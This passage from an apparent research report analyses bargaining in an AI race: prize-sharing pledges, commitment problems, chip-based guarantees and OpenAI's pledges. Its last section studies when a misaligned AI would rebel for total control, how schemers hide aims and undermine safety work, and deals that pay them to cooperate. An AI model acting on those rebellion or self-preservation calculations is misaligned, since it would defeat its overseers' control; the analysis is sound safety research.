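The model describes a clause with two numbers. The first is the share of the prize that the winner donates. The second, *donation enmity*, measures how bad a firm considers the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a catastrophe). The model assumes that firms can divide the prize, that no firm can win it without risking disaster, and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

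A pledge to donate part of the prize reduces what the winner keeps, but it also narrows the gap between winning and losing, because a firm benefits equally from the donation whoever makes it. The trailing firm then has less reason to cut corners, which allows the leader to take more precautions. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and each firm's enmity towards the other is 1. Without a pledge, the risk is 80%, and the expected value of the race is 0.2 for the leader and zero for the trailing firm. If donation enmity is 0.4, a pledge of 87% of the prize removes the risk. The leader's expected value more than triples to 0.65, and the trailing firm's rises to 0.52.

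Bova and colleagues found that firms would benefit from such clauses under a wide range of conditions. In their main case, two firms sign before either knows who is ahead, in a race of intermediate danger. Both gain from pledging the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. In more dangerous races, they would accept causes they like even less. With five closely matched firms and the highest enmity between them, the limit on donation enmity under the paper's formula is 0.97.

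If the firms sign after learning who is ahead, the limit is at least 0.5 in any race that isn't already safe, and they don't have to pledge everything. A firm that signed early would therefore usually want to stay in the deal after learning its position, although the eventual winner would prefer a weaker clause. Bova and colleagues advise against trying to win support for a clause by making a race more dangerous, because everyone could end up worse off if the clause then failed.

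These results depend on firms seeing some value in the causes that receive the money. A firm that wants resources only for its own aim may have a donation enmity of 1. A pledge then makes winning less valuable without making defeat any better, and the firms take no more precautions than before. Bova and colleagues mention that donation enmity would depend on who chooses the causes, and give the example of all competitors having an equal say. Two linear-value firms would then each direct half of the donation to their own aim, which lowers donation enmity to 0.5. In the example above, a pledge of 89% would remove the risk, leaving the winner's aim with 56% of all resources and the loser's with 44%.

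The clause works for rivals like these because it divides the prize almost equally between them. Sharing the prize can also eliminate the suicide region described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Laboratories in Gan's model race because they compete for a prize and because they ignore the danger to others. Racing carries more risk than a common limit on research would. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of that difference if racing at full speed carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the causes could be removed. In the model, a laboratory that holds back alone doesn't slow the others, because they still gain as much from speed as before.

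### Deals that depend on how rich the future proves

Nobody yet knows how many resources a civilisation could reach, and parties with different values can bargain over that uncertainty. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* illustrates this with two friends, one with concave values and one with convex values, who will each receive either 10 or 40 pieces of gold with equal probability. They agree that if both receive 10, the convex friend will give the concave friend some gold, and that if both receive 40, the concave friend will give back the same amount. Both benefit, because an extra piece of gold helps the concave friend most when gold is scarce and the convex friend most when it is plentiful.

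A friend with linear values would be indifferent to an even swap, because giving up 10 pieces when poor and gaining 10 when rich leaves the average at 25. But this friend would give 10 pieces for a promise of 11, and the friend with concave values would still benefit.

A satiable actor and a linear-value actor could settle a race in the same way. Suppose the future is equally likely to contain 1 unit of resources or 100, perhaps because other civilisations may already occupy most of the sky. The satiable actor wants only 1 unit. The table compares two deals against a race with even odds and a 20% risk of catastrophe.

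| Arrangement | Share of the satiable actor's wants met, on average | Linear-value actor's average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 40% | 20.2 units |
| Each gets half, however rich the future is | 75% | 25.25 units |
| The satiable actor gets 1 unit in either case, and the linear-value actor gets the rest | 100% | 49.5 units |

The last deal is the best of the three for both actors. It leaves the linear-value actor with nothing if the future turns out poor, but that possibility accounts for only about 1% of the resources it could expect. In the rich future, the satiable actor gives up 99 units that it has no use for.

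*Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (Dai 2014) applied this reasoning to the moral parliament. The delegates of different moral theories could trade votes between possible universes with different amounts of computing capacity. The total utilitarian delegates would give up votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. If our universe turned out to be small, a person who followed the parliament would give less weight to the utilitarian case for using all of its resources.

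That conclusion requires someone to honour a trade that never took place. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a later post that revisits the idea, acknowledges that a total utilitarian might not accept it. Real parties could instead sign an agreement before anyone knew how rich the future was. Once they found out, one of them would usually regret signing, so these deals rely especially heavily on the assumption that everyone keeps their promises.

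A deal can also benefit both parties if they want different places. Forethought describes a trade in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future it considers close to the best possible, even if one group is much smaller than the other. Two linear-value actors with different aims can't divide the galaxies so easily, because each wants all of them.

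Two actors with linear returns might still find uses of resources that serve both their aims. Center on Long-Term Risk imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, in an even race for advanced AI against animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in those ecosystems. If they kept the animals that matter most to the ecologists and replaced some of the others with robots or simulations that don't suffer, each side might get 60% of what a complete victory would bring. Each could expect only 50% from the race, even if it were safe. Forethought doubts that linear views would often benefit much from such combinations, because each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. In its example, two people both value worship but believe in different gods. Their views look similar, but either person could probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than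 with the other.

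## Could a promise to share an advanced AI be believed?

Suppose two racers agree to divide the future 58/42, and the stronger one then builds an AI that gives it total control. It no longer needs anything from its partner, and nobody can force it to hand over the 42%. The weaker racer can foresee this before it signs, so it may keep racing even though the terms are good. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one party will later have the power and the motive to break it, and the others can foresee this.

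### Why new power undoes old promises

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often manage without a sheriff, because anyone who cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. But a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate, and neither can a racer whose rival has gained total control.

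The same thing can happen to states that understand each other perfectly. If one state is growing stronger, it will later be able to demand more, and it cannot make a binding promise now that it won't. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the rival fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no later attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

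Powell shows how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose two patient states are equally strong and a war would destroy 20% of everything they are fighting over. Fighting now is worth 40% to each. If one state's chance of winning will soon rise to 70%, it can then insist on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Its rival keeps 44% and has no reason to fight. If the chance will rise to 80%, the rival would keep only 36%, so it attacks first. When d is the fraction that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning, its rival attacks if

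Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, the tipping point is a rise of 25 percentage points.

In this model, a rival certain to lose a war would still keep 20%, because the winner would rather concede that much than destroy it by fighting. But if total control of an advanced AI let its owner disarm everyone else without damage, the owner would have no reason to concede anything. A racer with a v of 0 would then get nothing by waiting, and would do better to race at any risk short of certain catastrophe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, also applies Fearon's article to AI, and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

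### How tempted would the winner be?

How much a winner gains by breaking its word depends on its values. The calculations here and under the next heading are this report's own. A winner that has promised its rival a share g can keep everything, which is worth u(1), or keep its promise and be left with 1 − g. Its temptation to cheat is

u(1) − u(1 − g).

The table gives the result for three promises, with nothing valued at 0 and everything at 1.

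| Values of the winner | Promised a tenth | Promised half | Promised nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (square of the share) | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Concave (square root of the share) | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Satiated at half | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

These numbers are also the minimum chance of losing everything needed to deter the winner from cheating. A winner with linear values that has promised half will keep its promise only if cheating carries at least a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. With square-root values, a 29% chance is enough. A winner that wants no more than half gains nothing by cheating, so even a slight preference for honesty would lead it to keep its promise.

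Many people feel bound by their word even if no one can punish them for breaking it. A winner that values keeping its promise at 0.1 on the same scale would honour a promise of up to 10% of all resources if its values are linear, up to 19% if they follow the square root, and up to 55% if it is satiated at half. A winner is also less tempted to break its promise if it places some value on what the rival would do with the resources. For a linear-value winner with a v of 0.3, the temptation to withhold a promised half falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

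An actor with linear values is harder to satisfy with a deal and harder to trust to keep it. For the earlier racers with winning chances of 60% and 40%, the weaker one's minimum share under linear values is 32%, which gives the stronger one a temptation of 0.32 to break the deal. Under square-root values, the minimum is about 10% and the temptation is only 0.05.

### Racing in secret

The party with the smaller share can cheat too. Suppose a deal lets one side build the AI and guarantees the second side a tenth. The second side could run a hidden project. It gets everything if the project succeeds, and nothing if the first side discovers the project or the AI causes a catastrophe. This is the opening choice between a sure tenth and a gamble for everything, so the second side will cheat if its chance of success is above 10% with linear values or 32% with square-root values, and never if it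 is satiated at a tenth. If a failed project could go unnoticed, the second side would keep its tenth after failing, so it would cheat at even lower chances of success.

Raising the smaller share makes a secret race less attractive, but it also gives the winner more to gain by breaking the promise. If two parties both value resources linearly, a division can keep both honest only if their chances of getting away with cheating add up to no more than 100%. If each has a 60% chance, no division works. Two parties who value resources by their square root could still trust each other with an equal split as long as neither had more than a 71% chance. But once one side is sure to gain total control, its chance of getting away with cheating is close to 100%, so a winner with linear values would keep a promise only if it had promised almost nothing.

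### Agreeing early and paying early

Parties may agree on generous terms while they don't yet know who will lead, but they will know by the time the promise has to be kept. The winner will then be as tempted to break it as if the agreement had been signed the day before. An early agreement helps mainly by giving the parties time to build a way to enforce it.

Giving benefits in advance would make trust unnecessary. In Powell's model, a state that is growing stronger can give the other side benefits now to make up for what it will take later. War breaks out when everything it can give today, plus everything it can credibly promise, is worth less to the other side than fighting. Sudden shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than gradual ones, because they leave less time to transfer benefits.

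A racer can't hand over galaxies in advance, though. Even the entire present world economy would be a negligible fraction of a tenth of 10^18 stars. A rival with satiable wants might take a large payment today and stop racing, but to a rival that values resources linearly, no payment possible today would be worth much compared with the chance it gives up.

### Building the AI together

The parties could instead run a joint project, so that neither has sole control. For example, each might hold part of a key needed to run the system and keep its own staff at every site. The weaker party would then rely on its part of the key and its staff rather than on its partner's goodwill.

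Such a project could still fail if the country that hosts the data centres seized them, if one partner's staff copied the model, or if a partner used what it learned in a secret project of its own. Fearon's analysis of first-strike advantages shows that the more likely a seizure is to succeed, the fewer ways of dividing the total both partners will accept. Suppose that each partner would lose 20% of the total in a fight, and that whoever moves first has a 60% chance of winning. Moving first is then worth 40% of the total on average, so each partner needs at least that share to leave the other alone. If moving first gives a 70% chance, each needs 50%, and only an equal split satisfies both. If it gives an 80% chance, each needs 60%, so no split can satisfy both.

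Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often been enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such advantages more often leave less room for agreement, which makes other problems harder to solve. A joint AI project might be an exception if one successful seizure could settle control of the AI permanently.

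### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, while it still had a nuclear monopoly, the United States offered to put atomic technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. A new international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

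Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect against Soviet opposition.

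Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. It also expected most UN members to side with the United States in any dispute over punishment. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it had a reliable way to check that nobody else was building them. Historians disagree about how much either government wanted the talks to succeed, so distrust only partly explains why they failed.

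The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. The Soviet Union could refuse and still catch up three years later, but a racer that loses to a rival with total control never gets another chance, so the weaker side in an AI race has more reason to accept an offer it can enforce. The stronger side, however, has more to lose by sharing. The United States could have scrapped its bombs without giving up its wealth or most of its other aims, whereas a winner that values resources linearly gives up half of everything it wants if it shares half of all resources.

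During the American monopoly, the Soviet Union also still had a large army in Europe and other ways to punish a broken promise. Inspectors can look for the uranium and large plants that atomic bombs require, but a thief can copy a finished AI model onto a few storage drives. Training and running the most powerful models still takes a great many specialised chips, so proposals for inspecting AI concentrate on those.

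### Guarantees built into chips

Onni Aarne and James Petrie discuss one such proposal in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each AI chip would have an extra processor sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and restrict what it does next. In a sharing agreement, these processors might block the most powerful model from running unless both parties had approved it.

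The parties would have to trust the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and a rival would expect similar sabotage in an American chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from both sides could design the processor together and justify every choice. If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. They could also put one side's enclosure inside the other's. A second set of protections might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which seems small compared with what is at stake.

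Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest having them take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 compromised devices, but only 0.1% with one. Sampling is fairly good protection against a secret race, because training a forbidden model takes many chips, but it is poor protection against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract a finished model. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but could make unregistered ones or stockpile older chips that lack the processor.

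Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation will deter any cheating that inspectors can detect. That is reasonable while the parties are roughly equal, but once one of them has total control, nobody can act on an inspector's report. To keep the agreement binding, the chips would have to prevent any party from gaining sole control for as long as the agreement lasts. A winner with a very capable AI could also design new chips outside the system, so the guarantees would have to cover chip factories and the AI's own research as well.

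### An AI that enforces the deal

A more ambitious remedy is to create an enforcer, which the rival actors currently lack. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a civilisation could have AI systems enforce its rules. Human institutions change over time because people die and their successors want different things. AI systems don't have to age, can make exact copies of themselves, and could preserve detailed instructions indefinitely by correcting errors in the record. If their goals changed anyway, someone might be able to reset them to an earlier state.

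The parties could therefore build a single AI whose goal was to divide all resources as they had agreed. Neither would gain total control, so neither would later be tempted to cheat. For two actors with linear returns to resources, this may be the only arrangement that could secure a large promised share over billions of years.

But they would have to know how to give an AI a goal reliably, which is the ability whose absence makes the race dangerous. If the joint AI were as dangerous as a race, two linear-value racers with a v of 0 would gain nothing by cooperating. One party's engineers might also hide a loyalty to their own side in the system, and testers might not find it. Assadi's reset adds a further difficulty, because whoever can reset the AI could also rewrite the deal. If nobody can, a mistake in the original terms may be permanent. (Whether people could trust an AI that made promises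 on its own behalf is a separate question.)

Assadi also mentions that advanced lie detection, if possible, might help people coordinate. It could reveal whether a leader secretly had linear values or was running a hidden project. It would do less to reassure a rival about the distant future, since a leader who sincerely intends to share may change their mind or lose office before doing so.

### Contracts and equity

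Companies in the same country may be able to rely on an ordinary contract while the courts are stronger than they are. Rivals could buy shares in each other, so that each would profit if the other won. But a company with total control could ignore a court order, and a government with total control could ignore its own courts. Equity is therefore a good way to share a powerful company's profits while courts can enforce shareholders' rights, but a weak way to secure a share of the future if the company gains total control.

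OpenAI shows how such terms can change before anyone has total control. From 2019, it capped its investors' profits and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes how a reorganisation in October 2025 removed the cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, instead received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It also lost its exclusive right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

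A 26% stake in an ordinary company could easily be worth more than a claim on profits that might never appear. But if the profits came to include most of the world's resources, the old terms would have given the nonprofit nearly all of those profits. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had opposed the reorganisation, worries that the right to extra shares could make the Foundation favour speed over caution.

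Outside enforcement did have some effect. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, won 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. For instance, the Foundation can halt the release of a model on safety grounds, and the company's directors must put its charitable mission above profit in safety decisions. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which may weaken both protections. The attorneys general could get these terms because the company still needed their cooperation, whereas a winner with total control would not need it.

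### OpenAI's pledge to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

This pledge binds the company that is behind. In the standard race model, the trailing team limits how careful the leader can be, so a trailing team that really stopped would let the leader take full precautions. The pledge also applies where a company gives up least by stopping, since "value-aligned" suggests a high v. An actor with a v of 0.9 and an even chance of winning would rather step aside for a safe project, even with no share, if a race carried more than about a 5% risk of catastrophe. With a v of 0.3, it would do so only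 above 54%. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was aligned and careful enough, so it could avoid the obligation by deciding that no rival qualified.

The pledge's current status is unclear. Not For Private Gain reports that the attorneys general required the reorganised company to adopt the Charter as the principles for pursuing its mission. But the company did not write the pledge into its certificate of incorporation, which the group says is needed to make the pledge legally binding.

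In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published five new principles that do not include the pledge. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says only that OpenAI expects to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" at times to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter, including the pledge, was still on OpenAI's website in late June. But the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published earlier that month names the five new principles as its guide. OpenAI seems to have stopped relying on the pledge without clearly withdrawing it, so a rival would be unwise to count on it.

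### What else is on offer

According to Euronews, Altman has also described the attraction of total control, writing on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, promise to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI and to work for widely shared economic gains. They also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

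A personal AGI could make most people far better off, giving those with satiable wants nearly everything they want. It would not give a rival with linear returns to resources any particular share of future resources, and people might lose it if the company that ran it withdrew access. Governments have made similarly general promises. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by the United States, that calls for narrowing the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries. The resolution is not binding and doesn't assign anyone a share.

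Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the governments of the United States or China. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating advanced models, warnings about serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to build ways to shut down their own models, even during training.

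The declaration refers to AI that is "widely available to all", but it has no terms for dividing benefits and gives no signatory any control over another's AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. Shared evaluations and early warnings could still help a later agreement, because they would make it harder to race in secret.

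Competition law could prevent stronger deals between companies. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to mediate such cooperation or at least make it possible. The companies' worries about antitrust law made many people suspect other motives. An agreement to stop competing and divide the proceeds would look much like a cartel, so the companies would probably need a government's permission for it.

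On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI also defends commercial competition as a way to keep power from becoming concentrated.

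| Offer | Shares control? | Shares benefits? | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge to step aside | OpenAI would help another project, on terms to be agreed | No fixed share | Mostly OpenAI's reputation |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation can halt a release and appoint directors | 26% of the company goes to a charity | Company law and two attorneys general |
| Altman and Pachocki's plan | Supports an international body that could slow development | A personal AGI for everyone, but no fixed share | OpenAI's reputation |
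| Paris Call | No | No, apart from a general aim of wide access | No stated penalties |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | No, but they would restrain every company that agreed | No | Companies have yet to agree on anything |

The proposed limits could make other promises easier to believe, although they don't divide anything themselves. In Powell's model, a promise fails when power shifts too far and too fast. If every leading company observed the same limit, none could get far enough ahead to break its word without fear of the others. A patient linear-value actor would lose little by waiting while the limits rose as safeguards improved. But if the limits permanently kept most of the universe out of reach, it would have the same reason to break them as to break a lasting ban.

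## Would an AI with linear values gamble for control in the same way?

An advanced AI may be more than the prize in a race. If its goals differ from its developers' goals, it might try to gain total control for itself. Its choice then resembles a state's choice between a deal and a race. It can cooperate and get whatever people allow it, or rebel and get everything or nothing. (Calculations below that don't come from a named work use invented numbers.)

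The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, which seems to make conflict with people likely. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less threatening in an AI that could lose. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. Its choice depends on how it values cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. If failure is worth 0 and success 1, it rebels when its chance of success is higher than the value it places on cooperating. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which different AIs would rebel, assuming they trust people's promises.

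| Values of the AI | Promised nothing | Promised a millionth of all resources | Promised a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (square of the share) | Any chance | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Linear | Any chance | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Concave (square root of the share) | Any chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Satiated at a millionth | Any chance | Never rebels | Never rebels |

Shulman made two proposals in case developers can't make AIs reliably safe. They could build AIs whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and they could make credible promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. The table suggests that neither proposal is enough alone. A satiable AI still rebels if cooperation brings it nothing, while a linear AI that trusts a promise of a hundredth of all resources still rebels if its chance of success is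 above 1%.

### An AI with little to lose

A state that stays out of a race keeps its territory and its people, but an AI that cooperates may keep nothing, because its developers can modify it, shut it down or replace it with a better model. An AI that is indifferent to people also lacks the fear that restrains most human racers, because humans losing control to it would be a success for it. Its only reason not to try is the chance of failing, and it loses little by failing if it expects its developers to replace it anyway.

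Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, proposes giving such an AI a better alternative to gambling for control. A *schemer* is an AI that hides its aims and works against its developers. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and should expect more capable models to make it obsolete. It could hope that one of those models gains control and either shares its goals or rewards it. But its successors may want something else, and it can't make an agreement with them before they exist.

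Under the proposed deal, the developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals that its goals differ from the developer's, stops undermining safety research and helps make later models safe. Most of the money stays in escrow until people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept its promises.

Redwood Research thinks that even an AI with linear returns to resources might accept a deal to give up its attempt at control in exchange for a share of humanity's resources. Suppose that without a deal, the early AI has a 0.5% chance of gaining control, a later AI has a 30% chance, and humanity keeps control otherwise. With a deal, the early AI gives up its own attempt and helps reduce the later AI's chance to 20%, which raises humanity's chance of keeping control from 69.5% to 80%. If the early AI trusted the promise, it would accept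 any share above 0.6% of the resources that humanity ends up controlling. Humanity could offer up to 13% and still be better off on average. Even if the AI thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that people would keep the promise, an offer of about 6% would be enough.

A stronger linear AI would require far more in return for cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers one with a 50% chance of taking over, which would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. It might not believe the offer, and receiving that much might put it in a position to seize the rest. Even for a task that reduced its chance of success from 50% to 49%, it would require almost 2% of the universe.

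### Checking each other's promises

An AI has reasons to doubt human promises. Developers control nearly all the information it sees, and they and their users will probably make it fake offers. Redwood Research adds that negotiating is itself risky for an AI, because by default it forgets the conversation while its developers keep whatever it revealed. Forethought draws on proposals by the researcher Lukas Finnveden and others for building trust, such as company policies on honesty towards AIs and a channel in which companies never make fake offers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (Pan, 2026) suggests giving priority to deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. Such deals would suit an AI with modest wants, but a linear AI wants galaxies, which nobody can hand over soon.

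People have at least as much reason to doubt an AI's promises. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs are unlikely to have a humanlike sense of honour. The commitment problem would also be harder to solve than between human rivals, because the AI that has to keep a promise may differ greatly from the one that made it. It may feel no more bound by that promise than most adults feel by what they promised at age four.

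The same source describes a case in which promises can work. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote programs called FairBots, which could read another program's code and cooperated only if they could prove that it would cooperate with them. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code differs. People can't yet read an AI's reasoning well enough to prove that it would keep a promise. This objection is strongest against letting an AI become superintelligent in return for a promise to share. It is weaker against Redwood Research's deals, in which people keep control and can check much of the AI's help before they pay for it.

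An AI might also change its values to make its promises believable. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. It rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off. The change helps only if others can at least partly observe it. The AI later worries that it may have hidden a mechanism that would restore its old goal, and its programmers would have even more reason to worry. An AI with linear values may therefore change them while it still needs other people's trust, but an AI already far more powerful than everyone else would not have this reason to do so.

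### War between humans and AIs

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein argues that the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially severe between such AIs and humans. The model is of little use for far stronger AIs, which would have little reason to bargain with us.

The first is a lack of good information. Tests measure AI capabilities poorly, people can't easily see how an AI reaches its decisions, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. They would also be fighting a new kind of war with new weapons, so they would have little history to help them estimate their chances, and both might expect to win.

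Power could also shift quickly. AIs gain abilities as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to improve themselves. A new generation of AI could plausibly shift the odds by more than 25 percentage points, the threshold for war in the earlier example from Powell's model. Goldstein considers AIs as a growing power, but a single model that is about to be replaced may be as powerful as it will ever be. That gives it a reason to act early, unless its chances are so poor that a deal is better.

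Goldstein's third obstacle is a lack of *focal points*, which are obvious lines that both sides expect each other to respect. Human enemies can limit a war by sparing each other's cities or fighting only within certain borders, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and designing AIs that analyse information similarly to humans. People could also give AIs territory, citizenship or a democratic state of their own. Territory would give a satiable AI something to lose, but any piece of the Earth would be worth almost nothing to an AI with linear values compared with the reachable stars. The effectiveness of a cap on capabilities depends much less on what the AI values, because the cap keeps the AI's chance of winning low.

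### The last human's townhouse

An AI with linear values is still much easier to bargain with than one with extremely convex values. In the earlier story from *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, the last human's house takes up about one part in two trillion of the world. The convex AI's best plan for seizing it has a 1 in 80 billion chance of success, and failure would set off the human's bomb, which would destroy the universe. The AI attacks anyway because the house has room for hundreds of trillions of bytes of memory, and each added bit would double the AI's utility.

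Linear values make an AI reckless when it has nothing but extremely careful once it has nearly everything. A linear AI that already had nearly everything would gain only one part in two trillion by taking the house, so it would attack only if its chance of failure were lower than that.

One commenter objects that convex AIs would soon gamble everything away, which is persuasive for an AI that keeps finding new bets. The essay's author replies that a lone superintelligence with many copies of itself might rarely have a chance to gain much by risking its existence. Another commenter adds that an AI able to take everyone else's resources has nobody left to gamble with. The danger may therefore come before the AI wins. The author expects a convex AI to take wild risks to begin colonising space even a second sooner, and to alarm its operators by doing so. The author roughly estimates that the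 expansion of the universe puts six stars a day out of reach. At that rate, a linear AI with 10^18 stars within reach would lose only about two parts in a quadrillion of them by waiting a year.

### Paying AIs that dislike risk

Forethought recommends training AIs to have *constant absolute risk aversion*, which means that they dislike a given gamble equally however rich they are. Its main example gives an AI with w dollars a utility of

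1 − e^(−0.01w).

This is 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394, and it never exceeds 1. The AI is therefore satiable, and very cheaply.

Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 would be enough to make it cooperate, or roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments by 10% a year. If it were 90% sure of payment, about $81 would be enough. But if it thought payment was less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would persuade it. An AI that was almost certain to win would have to be even more certain of being paid, so Forethought expects deals to work mainly with earlier, less powerful AIs. These AIs could reveal any misalignment and help people align the stronger ones.

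Too much risk aversion also causes problems. An extremely cautious AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than wait for a 51% chance of $394. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

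Cautious AIs could also deprive people of a warning, since a weak AI's failed rebellion might alert people to the danger. But a commenter in the forum discussion of *Risk-averse AIs* thinks people would probably dismiss the attempt as odd behaviour or one company's mistake.

### Would the training hold?

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on choices with small prizes and then tested them on choices with astronomically large ones. Before this training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, "Cooperate", about 2% of the time at the highest stakes. The two best methods raised this to around 70%, a large increase, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider the result reliable enough for a failsafe. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperated 70% of the time would have a 17% chance of cooperating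 five times in a row.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained models to behave like a character who describes itself as risk-averse. One test question gives the model $70,000 and a choice between two gambles, either of which could lose it all. The first has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000. Most people would probably take the second, but the character takes the first.

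When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original format. For two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. As a side effect, character training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to buy an AI's cooperation.

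An AI may not have stable values over resources. In the race game described earlier, relabeling the options changed some of a language model's choices. Redwood Research warns that an AI might scheme in one context and only chase short-term rewards in another, so the part that accepts a deal may not control what the AI does elsewhere. It is also unclear whose resources would count. Forethought suggests paying every running copy of a model, since a copy may not care what the others receive.

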